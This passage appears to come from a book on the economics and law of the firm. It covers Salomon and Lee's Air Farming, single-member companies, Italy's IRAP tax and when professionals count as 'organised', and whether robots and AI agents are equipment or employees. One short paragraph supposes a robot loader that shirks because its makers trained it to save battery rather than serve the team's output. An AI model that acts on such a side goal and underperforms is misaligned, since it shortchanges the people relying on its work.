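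Data from two Census surveys fit this fairly well. In 1987, owners drove about 18 per cent of the trucks with trailers that seldom find a return load and 14 per cent of the others. Over the next five years, on-board computers, which made drivers easier to monitor, spread, and the share of all trucks driven by their owners fell from 14.6 to 10.1 per cent. This fall is weak evidence that computers reduced driver ownership, since companies may simply have put them into trucks they already owned. Baker and Hubbard therefore compared changes within narrow segments, such as refrigerated food leaving California. Where computer use grew more, ownership shifted more from drivers to companies, particularly on long hauls, where a driver has the most scope to speed and then rest. Trucks with computers also used less fuel, and the difference was greater for company drivers than for owners.

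On this theory, a lone trucker who owns his truck is already a firm, like the translator with her laptop, whether or not he hires a loader. Hart counts machines, cash, client lists and rights under contracts among the firm's assets, but not the loader's strength and skill. Owning the truck gives the trucker the power over a loader that Roberts described, because he can keep the truck and let somebody else work with it. Hart and Moore, in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, add that an owner can dismiss one worker and keep the rest. A shopkeeper who hires the trucker's firm and dislikes one of its loaders has to drop the whole firm.

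Authority thus returns as a result of ownership, but only over people the owner can replace. If only one driver knows how to get a truck over a mountain road, a company that buys his truck gains little, because he can demand a large pay rise for driving it. Holmström argues in *The Firm as a Subeconomy* (1999) that Hart and Moore's model, taken literally, explains why individuals own assets but not why firms do. His complaint that these models contain no firms starts to matter once the trucker has registered a company and the company owns the truck.

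### A bundle of contracts

Michael Jensen and William Meckling did away with most of these distinctions in 1976. They called most organisations "simply legal fictions", each a nexus, or meeting point, for contracts among individuals. The trucker has contracts with his customers, his bank, his fuel supplier and perhaps a loader. Klein explains in the Mises Institute essay that, on this view, it hardly matters which of these people are inside the firm. The trucker's business was already a set of contracts before he hired anybody, and hiring the loader adds one more.

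This is a useful reminder that an employee's contract is one of many, but it dismisses the question without answering it. Hart points out that companies merge and split up all the time, at considerable expense, which would be odd if the boundary between them had no effect. The trucking figures also suggest that the boundary matters. Jensen and Meckling could reply that ownership of the truck is just another term people agree on. In that case, some terms change how people drive and bargain much more than others do, and a theory of firms has to identify those terms.

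### When the loaders are machines

Suppose the trucker replaces both men with robots that he owns. If one has a weak motor, the day's loading may fall to 50, and he still cannot tell from the load which robot is at fault. But it no longer follows that anybody slacks. Each man slacked because he felt all of his own effort and received only half of what it produced. A robot's effort is electricity and wear, and the trucker pays for both and keeps the whole 100. Spending 30 to gain 50 is as sensible for him as it is for a man working alone. If he employs a mechanic to find the weak motor, she may slack, and Alchian and Demsetz's argument then applies to her.

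Shirking returns if the robots have different owners. Suppose two truckers contribute one robot each and share the takings. Each bears 30 of wear on his own machine but gets back only 25, so he does better by setting his robot to lift less. The table for the two men applies unchanged, but the conflict is now between the owners.

A robot might also lift too little because its makers had trained it to save its battery. Any loader that acts on some goal other than the team's output can shirk, whether or not it has feelings. A fixed wage and the threat of dismissal discipline a man because he wants the money. They would not affect a program that has no use for money, so the trucker would have to retrain or replace the machine. Experiments have also found that AI agents can fail to coordinate even without any conflict over effort. Two robots owned by one person have no fee to divide, so Cheung's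 arbitrator has nothing to do.

The arguments for an employment relation apply less well to a robot. Simon's argument begins with a worker who accepts authority because he hardly minds which task he does, but a robot does not accept authority or prefer one task to another. Wernerfelt's depends on bargaining with someone who privately knows how burdensome each task is. The trucker does not bargain with a robot he owns, so a wage would not save him any bargaining. He still chooses the task and the robot still carries it out, but he uses a forklift in the same way, and that does not make it an employee.

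If he rents the robots, he again has someone to bargain with. The supplier bears costs that the trucker cannot see, such as repairs after heavy lifting, and the two may agree on a price per job or on a monthly fee for any job within certain limits. The monthly fee has the same form as Wernerfelt's employment contract, and so does a flat subscription to an AI agent. But the agreement is with the supplier, which is another business. In Jensen and Meckling's bundle of contracts, one contract with the supplier replaces the two with the loaders.

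The property-rights theory needs the least change to cover a business with no human workers. *The Firm as a Collection of Assets* (Moore 1991) starts from the premise that nobody can buy or sell human capital, so one person influences another by controlling physical capital. The premise doesn't hold if robots replace the two loaders, because the trucker can buy robots. He owns them, so he doesn't need the truck to influence them. The robots become assets of the firm like the truck, whereas the two men were never assets. If a firm is a collection of assets, the business is still a firm after its last worker leaves.

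One part of the theory does depend on workers having interests of their own. A human loader who could learn to pack the truck better may not bother if the owner will take the benefit, which is a drawback of giving the loader no share in the truck. A robot has no such benefit to lose, but the trucker now has to bargain with its supplier, who could act like the owner of the coal mine. Once the trucker has rebuilt his yard around one make of robot, the supplier can raise the price of the software that runs it. And if their contract doesn't cover whether the supplier may give a rival what the robots have learned in his yard, the trucker has less reason to teach them.

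## Lee's Air Farming: how one person can be owner, director and employee of a company

A trucker who works with two robots employs nobody under the authority test, because an employer needs a second person who has agreed to take orders. But in 1960 the Privy Council in London, then New Zealand's final court of appeal, decided that a man who owned almost all of a company and made all its decisions could also be its employee, so employment does not legally require a second human being.

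Geoffrey Lee was a New Zealand pilot who spread fertiliser on farmland from the air. In 1954 he had accountants form a company for this business. According to the Privy Council's *Lee v Lee's Air Farming Ltd* (1960), he received 2,999 of its 3,000 shares, and the last was to go to a solicitor. The company's articles, its internal rules, made him governing director for life with full control. They also required the company to employ him as chief pilot at £1,500 a year under the law of master and servant, which Coase used to test his definition of the firm.

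Lee died in March 1956 when his aircraft crashed during a top-dressing job. His widow, Catherine Lee, who had four young children, claimed £2,430 in compensation from the company. New Zealand law made employers liable for accidents to a "worker", defined as someone with a contract of service. The company, which Lee had controlled, argued in court that he had never been its worker. It had taken out the compulsory insurance, at premiums based on his salary, and according to a newspaper report in the archive Papers Past, Catherine Lee's lawyer said at the hearing that her real opponents were the insurers.

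### Who gave the pilot his orders

New Zealand's Court of Appeal rejected the claim. Mr Justice North said Lee had "the duty both of giving orders and obeying them", and the court concluded that a governing director with such powers could not also be a servant. Coase would probably have agreed, because nobody could tell Lee what to do.

The Privy Council reversed the decision. It reasoned that because the company was genuine, which nobody disputed, it was a legal person distinct from Lee. The two could therefore make a contract with each other, even though Lee acted for the company in making it. Because this was a contract of service, the company was entitled to give its pilot orders. Lee would give those orders on the company's behalf as director and carry them out as pilot. In the words of the case summary, a person may "acting in one capacity give orders to himself in another capacity".

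Lord Morris, who delivered the judgment, also noted that the farmers had contracts only with the company and that the company entered Lee's pay in a wages book, according to a press report, Papers Past's *Privy Council Appeal*. He reasoned that Lee was clearly not acting as a director while he spread fertiliser. If Lee was not acting as an employee either, it was hard to say in what capacity he was flying the company's aeroplane.

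Catherine Lee's lawyers pointed out that the Court of Appeal had contradicted itself by accepting that the company was independent enough of Lee to make a contract with him while denying that it could give him orders. They also argued that the company had a "latent power of control", which would emerge if the shares changed hands or the company went into liquidation. If Lee had sold his shares and the buyer had replaced him as director, the new director could have sent him to a different farm under his existing contract. This seems the best answer to the Court of Appeal, because a right to give orders can exist even when the only person able to use it is the one who would have to obey.

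Lee's contract with his company gave him a place in an insurance scheme, but it did not make him an employee in Coase's economic sense. Coase's employer saves the cost of bargaining with somebody else over each task, and Lee had nobody to bargain with. The company also could not dismiss him against his will as long as he controlled it.

Wilson (1961) criticised the legal reasoning in the case note *Salomon's Case Deters Attempts to Lift the Veil*, arguing that the judges had treated two separate questions as one. The first is whether a one-man company is a valid legal person, which an earlier case had settled. The second is whether its director may also be its worker, which does not follow from the company's existence. Wilson did not think the result was wrong, since other English cases had already allowed directors to hold both positions, but suspected that the judges also wanted the widow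 to be compensated.

Later courts have followed the ruling. In a judgment on BAILII, a British employment tribunal treated it as settled that even a company's only director and controlling shareholder may be its employee if the contract is not a sham. In 1999 the English Court of Appeal let a managing director who held all the shares in his insolvent company claim unpaid wages from a state fund. The argument against him was that a controlling shareholder can block his own dismissal, a form of the New Zealand objection.

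Catherine Lee received her compensation in June 1961. Papers Past's *Compensation Court Judgment Given After Privy Council Ruling* reports that her lawyer told the court a company director had contributed to her costs out of gratitude. The director had claimed compensation from his own company, and after the Privy Council's decision he had been paid in full without going to court.

### Salomon and his six relatives

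The earlier case concerned Aron Salomon, who had made boots in east London for more than thirty years as the sole owner of his business. Four of his sons worked for him and kept asking for a share in the business. In 1892 he sold it to a new company. The Companies Act of 1862 required seven members, so Salomon, his wife and five of their children took one share each. He then took another 20,000, giving him 20,001 of the 20,007 shares. As part of the price, the company also issued him £10,000 of debentures, which are loans secured on its property. If the company failed, their holder would be repaid before its ordinary suppliers.

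The company failed within about a year, after strikes and a slump in the boot trade. By then Salomon had used the debentures to borrow £5,000 for it from a man named Broderip. Once Broderip had his money back, about £1,055 remained. Salomon claimed this, which would leave nothing for the unsecured creditors, who were owed £7,733.

The trial judge thought that the company was merely Salomon's agent and that Salomon therefore had to cover its debts. The Court of Appeal also held him liable, but on the ground that the company was his trustee and the arrangement an abuse of the Act. One of its judges wrote that Parliament had wanted seven members with "a mind and a will of their own".

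The House of Lords reversed this in *Salomon v. Salomon & Co Ltd* (1897). Lord Halsbury pointed out that a company has to exist before it can be anyone's agent, and if it existed, the business belonged to it and not to Salomon. The Act required seven shareholders with at least one share each but did not require them to be independent of one another, and Halsbury refused to add that condition. Lord Herschell saw no reason to let three or four people trade with limited liability through a company but not one person, if they met the same formal requirements. He conceded that Parliament had perhaps never thought of a company like this.

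The judges were less convincing about the creditors. They said anyone dealing with the company could have looked up who held the shares and debentures. Lord Watson accepted that creditors never look at the register of debentures, but thought they had to bear the consequences. Lord Macnaghten would have preferred a law that put suppliers' recent bills ahead of secured lenders, and called the existing position "a great scandal". British insolvency law now reserves part of the proceeds of some secured property for unsecured creditors.

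The Act's requirement of seven members matters most for the question of what makes a firm, because six of them could be relatives who did no work in the business. Salomon's business already had employees and divided work when he was its sole owner, and incorporation changed neither. Lee may not have worked alone either, since Wilson mentions insurance policies covering "all the employees", but the Privy Council's reasoning does not depend on there being other employees.

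### From seven members to one

After *Salomon*, the extra members were a formality. Britain reduced the minimum number of members for private companies to two in 1907. New Zealand also required two, which is why the solicitor held one share in Lee's company.

By the 1980s some European countries had also stopped requiring a second member. The Council of the European Communities (1989), in its *Twelfth Council Company Law Directive*, told the others to do the same by 1992, so that individual entrepreneurs throughout the Community could limit their liability. Britain did so in 1992. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2009/102/EC* (2009) restates the rules. A company may have a sole member from the day it is formed, or may come to have one when somebody buys all the shares. A public register, or one that the company keeps open to the public, must then show who that member is.

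The directive also gives the sole member all the powers of a shareholders' meeting, but requires the member to record the decisions in writing. Contracts between the member and the company must also be recorded in writing when the member signs for both sides, although countries may exempt everyday dealings on normal terms. If the translator's company rents a room in her flat, the lease should be in writing. Otherwise, if the company fails, she could invent a debt that it owed her.

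In the United States, a one-person business that wants limited liability usually becomes a limited liability company, or LLC. Wyoming passed the first state LLC law in 1977. Many early state laws required at least two members, but most states dropped this requirement around 1997, when new federal tax rules took effect that settled how to tax an LLC with only one. Legislators have since begun to consider companies with no human manager or member.

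### A debt of £100,000

Suppose the translator borrows £100,000 from a bank to buy a rival's translation memory. Her clients then leave, and the business property is worth £30,000. She also owns a flat worth £120,000 after the mortgage. The table shows who bears the loss, leaving out interest and legal costs.

| How she trades | Bank recovers | Bank loses | She pays from private property |
|---|---|---|---|
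| As a sole trader | £100,000 | £0 | £70,000 |
| Through a company | £30,000 | £70,000 | £0 |
| Through a company, with her personal guarantee of up to £60,000 | £90,000 | £10,000 | £60,000 |
| Through a company that also owes her £20,000, secured on the database | £10,000 | £90,000 | £0 |

As a sole trader she owes the money herself, so the bank can claim her flat once the business property is gone. If the company is the borrower, the bank can claim only what the company owns. She loses whatever she invested in it but keeps her flat. In the last row she is in Salomon's position, having lent her own company £20,000 with security. She takes the first £20,000 from the sale of its property, and the bank gets what is left.

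Banks often ask the owner of a small company for a personal guarantee, so that they can collect from the owner if the company doesn't pay. Suppliers and customers with small claims can seldom get one. Limited liability therefore tends to protect the owner of a one-person company best against the creditors least able to bargain.

Courts can also disregard the separation between company and owner, a step lawyers call piercing the corporate veil, but they seldom do. Out-Law News reports a case in which a landlord sued both a company and its director, Persad, over unpaid rent. The Privy Council refused to hold Persad liable, and Lord Neuberger warned that calling a company a "front" is not enough. English courts look for something more specific, such as using a company to escape a duty the owner already has. In a 1962 case, a man who had agreed to sell his house changed his mind and transferred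 it to a company he controlled. The judge ordered both him and the company to transfer the house to the buyer.

Other rules make directors pay without piercing the veil. In Britain, a director who keeps trading after she should have seen that the company could not avoid insolvency may have to contribute to its debts. She may also be liable for harm she personally causes, although working through a company can protect her even then. In 1991 New Zealand's Court of Appeal held an adviser's one-man company liable for careless advice to a raspberry grower. The adviser himself was not liable, because he had not taken on personal responsibility for the advice.

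Treating the company's property as separate from the owner's can also hurt the owner. A landowner in Northern Ireland named Macaura sold his timber to a company in which he and his nominees held all the shares, but he kept the fire insurance in his own name. The timber burned two weeks later. In 1925 the House of Lords held that the insurers owed him nothing, because the timber belonged to the company.

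Forming a company also changes how the owner is taxed. In Britain, a sole trader pays income tax on her whole profit, even if she leaves the money in the business. If she forms a company, it pays corporation tax on its profit, and she pays income tax on any salary or dividends it pays her. The company can deduct her salary as an expense but not her dividends, so the total tax depends on how much she takes in each form.

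When a sole trader dies, her tools and debts pass to her estate, and contracts that depend on her personal skill usually end. A company outlives its owner, and its shares pass to her heirs, who can appoint another director. A translation company may not be worth much without its only translator, but the company's survival can still matter, as it did for Catherine Lee. If her husband had traded in his own name, he would have had no employer from whom she could claim workers' compensation.

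### Where other laws draw the line

Some laws do require two persons. Under the *Partnership Act 1890*, which still governs ordinary partnerships in Britain, people who carry on a business together for profit are "called collectively a firm". The translator cannot be a firm on her own under this Act, but if she takes on a partner, the two of them are a firm even if they never register anything. In Scotland that firm is also a legal person, but in England it is not. Lee's company was a legal person but not a firm in the Act's sense.

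A company can be a partner, so a partnership does not need two human beings. The translator could go into partnership with her own company, and the two would legally be a firm. Hodgson would not count them as one, because he requires an organisation of two or more people. As the example shows, counting legal persons reveals little about who does the work.

European Union competition law ignores legal form almost entirely. It applies to "undertakings", which the EU's Court of Justice defined in *Höfner and Elser v Macrotron* (1991) as entities engaged in an economic activity, whatever their legal status or financing. A self-employed translator qualifies, so she may not agree on minimum fees with her rivals. If one of them hires her as an ordinary employee, she becomes part of that rival's undertaking and is no longer one herself. Registering a company does not give her a second undertaking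 to make agreements with. In *Hydrotherm v Compact* (1984) the court counted a man and the businesses he controlled as a single undertaking because they had the same interests. Demsetz defined a firm in a similar way, by what it does for others rather than by how many people are in it.

US federal income tax law goes further and, by default, treats an LLC with one human member as if it did not exist. The owner reports its profits as her own. She also cannot be its employee for tax purposes, so an American Lee who flew for his own LLC would pay tax as a self-employed pilot. The owner can instead choose to have the LLC taxed as a corporation. The default tax treatment does not affect her liability, so if the LLC borrows the £100,000, the bank must still treat the company as the borrower.

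### Separate capacities and separate property

In *Salomon* and *Lee*, the judges asked whether the company was properly formed, which property and debts belonged to it, and in what capacity its owner had acted. Neither decision depended on how the work was divided. A person working alone can meet the legal requirements with some paperwork and a second bank account. But registration gives her no one to share tasks with, so it brings none of the gains that Smith or Becker and Murphy attributed to dividing work.

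A business's property can be kept separate from its owner's without a separate legal person. The European directive does not require a country to allow one-member companies if it lets sole traders limit their liability to a sum set aside for the business, with equivalent safeguards. Since 2022, business creditors of new sole traders in France have by default been unable to claim most of the traders' private property. But such a trader has no second capacity in which to act. She has no company to hire her, so she could not have made Lee's contract.

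Lee's contract of service with the company needed a legal person on each side, and Lee was one of them. If an autopilot had done the flying, the company would still have owned the aircraft, billed the farmers and owed its debts. But it could not have employed the autopilot, because software cannot agree to a contract of service unless the law makes it a person.

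## Italy's regional business tax: a law that had to measure organisation

In 1998 Italy introduced a regional business tax, IRAP (*imposta regionale sulle attività produttive*), which self-employed people owed only if their activity was "autonomously organised". No statute defined the phrase, so the courts had to decide when a self-employed person had an organisation, a question the judges in *Salomon* and *Lee* did not have to decide.

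Article 2 of *Decreto legislativo del 15 dicembre 1997, n. 446* (1997) applies the tax, known as IRAP, to anyone who regularly carries on an autonomously organised activity of producing or trading goods or providing services. It treats the activity of companies and other entities, including state bodies, as meeting this condition in every case. A translator with a one-woman company would therefore have owed IRAP without any inquiry into how she worked. If she had traded in her own name, a judge might have had to consider her desk, software and payroll to decide whether her activity was autonomously organised.

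Sepe's *Sviluppi della giurisprudenza in materia di IRAP* reports that an amendment added the words "autonomously organised" to the original decree in April 1998. Cicala, a senior tax judge, explains that the amendment was meant to prevent a constitutional ruling like the one of 1980, which had exempted almost all self-employed people from an earlier local income tax.

IRAP taxes the value a business adds, not its profit. Under the original rules, a business could deduct most of its costs from its receipts, but not wages or interest. Suppose an accountant takes €200,000 in fees, spends €30,000 on rent and software, and pays two assistants a total of €80,000. Her profit is €90,000, but the tax is calculated on €170,000. At an assumed rate of 4 per cent, she owes €6,800 if she has an autonomous organisation and nothing if she does not. Later amendments changed the calculation several times.

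### Working without an organisation

Tax courts, including those in Turin and Trapani, asked Italy's constitutional court, the Corte costituzionale, to strike the tax down. They objected, among other things, that it treated a lawyer or a doctor like a business. The court upheld the tax in *Sentenza 156/2001* (2001). It reasoned that the tax falls on new wealth before the organiser of an activity shares it out with lenders and employees, and that this wealth shows the same ability to pay whether an enterprise or a professional practice creates it.

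But the judges accepted part of the objection. They wrote that an enterprise is by definition organised, whereas a professional can work without organising capital or other people's labour. A professional who works this way owes no IRAP. Because the legislature had set no criteria, the court treated whether an organisation was present as purely a question of fact.

That left the matter to the tax courts, where professionals who had paid the tax sued to get it back. In *Irap- nozione di autonoma organizzazione secondo le varie categorie di contribuenti*, the Italian lawyers Villani and Lamorgese (2016) collected rulings on occupations from acting to farming. They report that in 2014 parliament told the government to draw up objective criteria, but the government never did. A 2015 law settled the matter only for hospital doctors who earned more than 75 per cent of their income under an agreement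 with the hospital where they practised. These doctors normally counted as having no organisation, however much they earned.

Cicala adds that an organisation must be more than a worker's sensible arrangement of her own work. A translator does not have one just because she plans her week and keeps her glossaries in order.

### The test of 2016

The Corte di cassazione, Italy's highest court for appeals on points of law, worked out a test in 2007 and restated it in 2009. In May 2016 its joint chambers, which settle disagreements among the court's own judges, revised it in judgment 9451, which Foroeuropeo's *Niente IRAP con un solo dipendente* reproduces in part. A self-employed person has an autonomous organisation if she is responsible for it and also does at least one of the following:

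- she uses equipment beyond the minimum that people normally need to do the work without an organisation;
- she regularly uses other people's work, beyond one helper who does secretarial or "merely executive" tasks, meaning tasks that consist of carrying out instructions.

The requirement of responsibility excludes people who work inside somebody else's structure. In one case in Villani and Lamorgese's collection, a professional worked in his father's office, using a room and a computer his father had lent him. The son did not owe the tax because the organisation was his father's.

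On equipment, the court disregarded a home office with a library, a fax machine and a word processor, but held that a professional with a fully equipped practice had an organisation. Giustizia tributaria (2025) summarises the case of a small haulier with one vehicle, no staff and tools of little value. The tax court held that he had no organisation.

The joint chambers also explained that help counts only if the helper's tasks combine with the taxpayer's own professional skill, because only then does it add "that something more" which justifies the tax. One secretary does not count because a secretary's contribution is too general. One of the 2007 judgments, the Corte di cassazione's *Sentenza 16 febbraio 2007, n. 3680*, on a television presenter, had similarly referred to an appreciable increase in a self-employed worker's earning capacity.

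This test is stricter than that of Puranam and colleagues, for whom a lawyer and her secretary can be an organisation as soon as they divide the work and combine the results. But it is also looser, because equipment alone can satisfy it. Someone who works by herself in a lavishly equipped workshop may have an "organisation" for IRAP although she has nobody to coordinate with. The Italian test looks at what either divided work or assets add to the owner's own labour.

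### A lawyer, a doctor and an accountant

Under the 2016 judgment, a lawyer with one secretary and ordinary office equipment owes no IRAP. Two years earlier she might have had to pay it. Armellino quotes a 2014 ruling on part-time secretaries, in which the same court held that having any employee made a professional liable, even if the employee could not stand in for the professional. The joint chambers rejected this view in a case that, according to Festa's *Esenzione IRAP dei lavoratori autonomi con personale di segreteria*, involved a single secretary and minimal equipment. The lawyer would probably have to pay if her secretary started drafting pleadings. Occasional help from colleagues is less likely to make her liable, since in January 2016 the court accepted that a lawyer who made small, sporadic payments to staff and outside collaborators had no organisation.

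The Corte di cassazione held in 2013 that when a doctor has costly equipment, judges must consider how essential it is to the doctor's work, not just its price. A radiologist cannot work without a scanner, so even an expensive one may be part of the minimum the work requires. A family doctor who buys the same scanner to offer something that other practices lack has probably gone beyond that minimum. In 2015 the court held that a doctor under contract to a local health authority owed the tax if equipment and helpers served to attract more patients, or to keep them by treating them better. The two rulings are hard to reconcile fully, because a radiologist's indispensable scanner also attracts patients. A high income does not by itself show organisation. In 2016 the court disregarded the large earnings of a doctor who had no helpers and used only a car and modest equipment.

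The accountant with two qualified assistants should lose under the reasoning of the 2016 judgment. The assistants prepare accounts and tax returns, which is her own profession, so their work combines with her skill. She would presumably lose even with one such assistant, because the exception covers only secretarial and executive tasks. She might still avoid the tax on some of her income, because another 2016 ruling exempted what an accountant earned as a director or auditor of companies, provided he did this work personally and without significant equipment or helpers.

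The law is less clear when there are two helpers and both have simple tasks. Sistema Ratio describes a dentist who claimed back IRAP for 2018 to 2021 and had two chairside assistants, who also did occasional office work. The revenue agency argued that the 2016 judgment set the limit at one helper. The wording supports the agency, since the joint chambers wrote that the minimum for labour stops at one. But their reasoning is more favourable to the dentist, because a second person passing instruments does not obviously add more professional skill than the first. The Corte di cassazione does not revisit a lower court's finding on organisation if the reasons are adequate, so two dentists with identical practices could get different rulings.

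### Entrepreneurs and small entrepreneurs

Italy's Civil Code of 1942 used the word "organised" long before IRAP. Article 2082 defines an entrepreneur as someone who professionally carries on an organised economic activity to produce or exchange goods or services. Article 2083 adds a category of small entrepreneurs, which includes farmers who work their own land, artisans, small traders, and others who organise their activity mainly around their own and their family's labour. A cobbler who works alone can therefore be an entrepreneur, although a small one. The Code has separate rules for the professions, which is why the Corte costituzionale could imagine a lawyer without an organisation.

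In *Cassazione civile, sez. un., 26 maggio 2009, n. 12108* (2009), the joint chambers of the Corte di cassazione held that sales agents owed IRAP only if they were shown to have an autonomous organisation. The Agenzia delle Entrate, the revenue agency, classed these agents as commercial entrepreneurs under the Code, and tax officials came close to treating them as organised by definition. If that were true of every entrepreneur, every cobbler and taxi driver should have owed the tax. A year later, the court applied its ruling to artisans, taxi drivers and farmers too.

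"Organised" in the Code and "autonomously organised" in the tax decree therefore mean different things. The Fondazione Nazionale dei Commercialisti, a research foundation for accountants, describes the organisation that IRAP requires as "depersonalising", meaning that it produces wealth independently of the entrepreneur. A cobbler's workshop doesn't fit this description, because it stops when he does. The Code counts a family shop as a small enterprise if a couple and their daughter do most of the work. But in 2016 the Corte di cassazione held that the owner of a family business owes IRAP, because the relatives' work adds something to what the owner could produce alone.

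### Individuals leave the tax

From the 2022 tax year, parliament exempted all individuals who carry on a business or profession in their own name, to cut their taxes and spare the courts the case-by-case inquiries. The exemption is not retroactive, so the old test still governs disputes over earlier years, as the finance ministry told a parliamentary committee (Finanza e Fisco, *Esclusione dal 2022 dall'IRAP delle persone fisiche imprenditori individuali e autonomi*).

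IRAP now depends mainly on a business's legal form and no longer on its organisation. An accountant who employs twenty people in her own name owes no IRAP, while one who works alone through a company still does. Geoffrey Lee could change his legal form with some paperwork.

Professional associations fall between the two. The joint chambers of the Corte di cassazione held in *Cass., sez. un., 14 aprile 2016, n. 7371* (2016) that companies and entities count as organised by law, and applied this to professionals who practise jointly. After the exemption, two notaries in Florence and their association asked for a refund for 2022. The Corte costituzionale's *Sentenza 153/2026* (2026) interpreted the law in the notaries' favour. An association owes IRAP only if its members really practise together, so that the work belongs to the association and not to any one of them. If they only share rent,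 equipment and support staff, they remain exempt individuals. The revenue agency must now prove joint practice. Notaries will usually be exempt because each holds a public office personally.

This is closer to what organisation theorists mean by an organisation than the 2016 test was. Two notaries who share a photocopier and a receptionist split the costs, but each does their own work for their own clients.

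### AI agents as equipment or as help

No Italian court appears to have decided whether AI agents count as equipment or as help under the 2016 test, and Italian writers on AI and taxation have concentrated on other questions. The analysis below is therefore an inference from the rulings rather than established Italian law.

Most Italian commentary on the legal status of AI favours treating agents as equipment. Canè (2023), in *Sviluppi in tema di soggettività tributaria. Il caso dell'intelligenza artificiale*, argues that AI cannot be a taxpayer because it remains an instrument and the ability to pay belongs to whoever uses it, though a legislature might choose to tax wealth made with such powerful instruments more heavily. A paper from the national accountants' council and its research foundation, CNDCEC-FNC (2024), quotes the view that existing categories are enough, and that AI may be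 a product, a tool, a service or software. Fabiano (2025), in *Alcune note su intelligenza artificiale e professioni intellettuali*, finds that Italy's 2025 AI law, which has an article on the professions, shares with the EU's AI Act the principle that AI should serve people as a tool. A discussion paper for accountants in Press Magazine's *IA scenari opportunità e rischi* (2023) compares generative AI to a helper whose skills will grow very quickly, but the comparison is about what the technology can do for a practice, not how the law should classify it.

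The wording of the test also favours treating software as equipment. The Italian phrase for help is *lavoro altrui*, the work of others, and software is not another person. Suppose the accountant replaces her two assistants with AI agents, which prepare the accounts and returns for her to check. She then has no helpers, so the result depends on whether the agents exceed the minimum that accountants normally need. They may well exceed it if few accountants use them, but once nearly all do, the agents become part of the minimum, like the word processor in the home office. She could therefore have an organisation one year and not have one a few years later, while using the same software.

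The court's reason for exempting secretaries leads to a different result. The court asked whether help combines with the taxpayer's professional skill, and agents that prepare tax returns do this as much as the two assistants did. An agent that only answers the telephone and books appointments would be more like the secretary. A judge who cared more about the reason than the wording could reach that result by treating the more capable agents as equipment beyond the minimum, even if they cost very little. The 2013 ruling on doctors partly supports this, because it gave the equipment's role more weight than its price.

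The accountant might also be buying help from the company that supplies the agents. The company is a legal person, and she pays it regularly, whereas the lawyer used outside collaborators only occasionally. But nobody at the company prepares her clients' returns, so the arrangement looks more like renting a machine than engaging another accountant.

The agents seem better classified as equipment, although that leaves it uncertain whether she would owe the tax. If they cost €20,000 a year and the accountant may deduct that as an ordinary expense, the original rules would tax her on €150,000. At 4 per cent, she would owe €6,000 if the agents exceeded the minimum and nothing if they did not. The classification hardly matters for IRAP today, because the tax now depends on her legal form and not on who or what prepares the returns.

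## The first employee: when a self-employed person gains by hiring

Under Italy's 2016 test, a helper counted only if her work added something to the owner's skill. For a self-employed person to gain by hiring, the helper must meet a higher bar and add more than she costs. The Census Bureau (2026) counted 30,427,808 American nonemployer businesses, which have receipts but no paid employees, in 2023. They made up 78.4 per cent of all business establishments and took in nearly $1.8 trillion.

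That is a little under $60,000 each, before expenses. Nonemployers took in about 3.6 per cent of the receipts of all 36.4 million American businesses, which the Census Bureau (2025) put at $50.0 trillion. The Census Bureau instead compares nonemployers' total with gross domestic product, of which it would be 6.4 per cent. That comparison is less fair because receipts include what businesses spend on one another's goods, which GDP leaves out.

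Many of these businesses are sidelines. The Census Bureau counts any business that is subject to federal income tax, has no paid employees and takes in at least $1,000 a year, or $1 in construction (*Census Bureau Releases 2024 Nonemployer Statistics*, 2026), so it includes a teacher who earns $1,500 by translating in the evenings. People who file taxes for more than one business may be counted twice (Gig Economy Data Hub, *Nonemployer Statistics (NES)*). At the other extreme, the figures in Shoemaker's *Census Bureau Statistics Shed Light on Self-Employment by Sector and State* (2025) add up to fewer than a thousand nonemployers with receipts above $5 million.

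### Who hires

Fairlie and Miranda (2017), in *Taking the Leap*, studied when American businesses that start without employees hire their first one. Their largest dataset covers all 4.4 million such businesses that started in 1997. They also used the Kauffman Firm Survey, which followed businesses founded in 2004 and includes more businesses that intend to grow.

| Businesses that started without employees | Hired within one year | Hired within seven years |
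|---|---|---|
| All, started in 1997 | 1.9% | 2.5% |
| With an employer identification number, started in 1997 | 11.0% | 14.3% |
| Incorporated, started in 1997 | 16.2% | 21.2% |
| In the Kauffman survey, started in 2004 | 38.0% | 58.8% |

Fairlie and Miranda regard the 1997 figures as minimums, because they could lose track of a business that changed its name or tax number when it began to hire. The figures for incorporated businesses may instead be too high, because a corporation that pays its owner a wage has a paid employee. Some of these first hires may be owners who, like Geoffrey Lee, went onto their own company's payroll.

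Nearly four fifths of the 1997 businesses that hired within seven years did so in the first year. This suggests that many owners decide to hire when they start the business and few work alone for years until they have too much to do. It also makes the link with incorporation hard to interpret, because an owner who already plans to hire may incorporate for that reason.

In the Kauffman survey, wholesalers were the most likely to hire. Businesses owned by women were about ten percentage points less likely than those owned by men to have hired after one, two or seven years. When Fairlie and Miranda compared owners of similar background in the same industries, the gap was nine points after two years but under four after seven, too small to distinguish from chance. The owner's education made little difference. Businesses with more assets or with intellectual property, such as patents and trademarks,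 were more likely to hire. This fits the property-rights theory, in which an owner's assets give others a reason to work for her, but the plan to hire may instead come first and lead the owner to buy equipment.

A US government experiment used a lottery to give out free business courses, and 343 of the applicants owned businesses that had never had an employee. Fairlie and Miranda found no evidence that winning a place made these owners more likely to hire, although the group was too small to rule out a modest effect.

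### What an employee costs

If the translator worked in the United States, hiring her first employee would involve a lot of paperwork. Fairlie and Miranda list an employer identification number, a wage and tax statement, a check that the employee may legally work, a report to the state, and registration for workers' compensation and unemployment insurance. Some states also require disability insurance. She would then have to meet payroll every month, including months when no client paid her.

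The translator also has to supervise the assistant. Suppose she takes in $60,000 a year alone, and the assistant would cost $45,000 in wages, taxes and insurance. If checking the assistant's drafts takes a quarter of her working time, she gives up $15,000 of her own income. She gains only if the assistant brings in more than $60,000. If she took in $200,000 a year alone, the checking would cost her $50,000, and the assistant would have to bring in more than $95,000.

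Fairlie and Miranda suspect that owners care most about whether present and future revenue will cover the extra expense of hiring. But the Innovation Growth Lab's *Taking the Leap*, a summary of the research, reports that a young business's revenue does not strongly predict when it first hires. The example suggests that this is because high revenue makes it easier to pay a wage but can also mean that the owner loses more income by spending time on supervision.

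### An expert and ten beginners

In *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (2000), the economist Luis Garicano built a model based on the time experts spend helping others. Production workers learn to solve the most common problems and pass the unusual ones to specialists. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, described his own job similarly in 1924: "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions." *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) uses a version with one expert and a single layer of workers, which is simple enough to apply to the translator.

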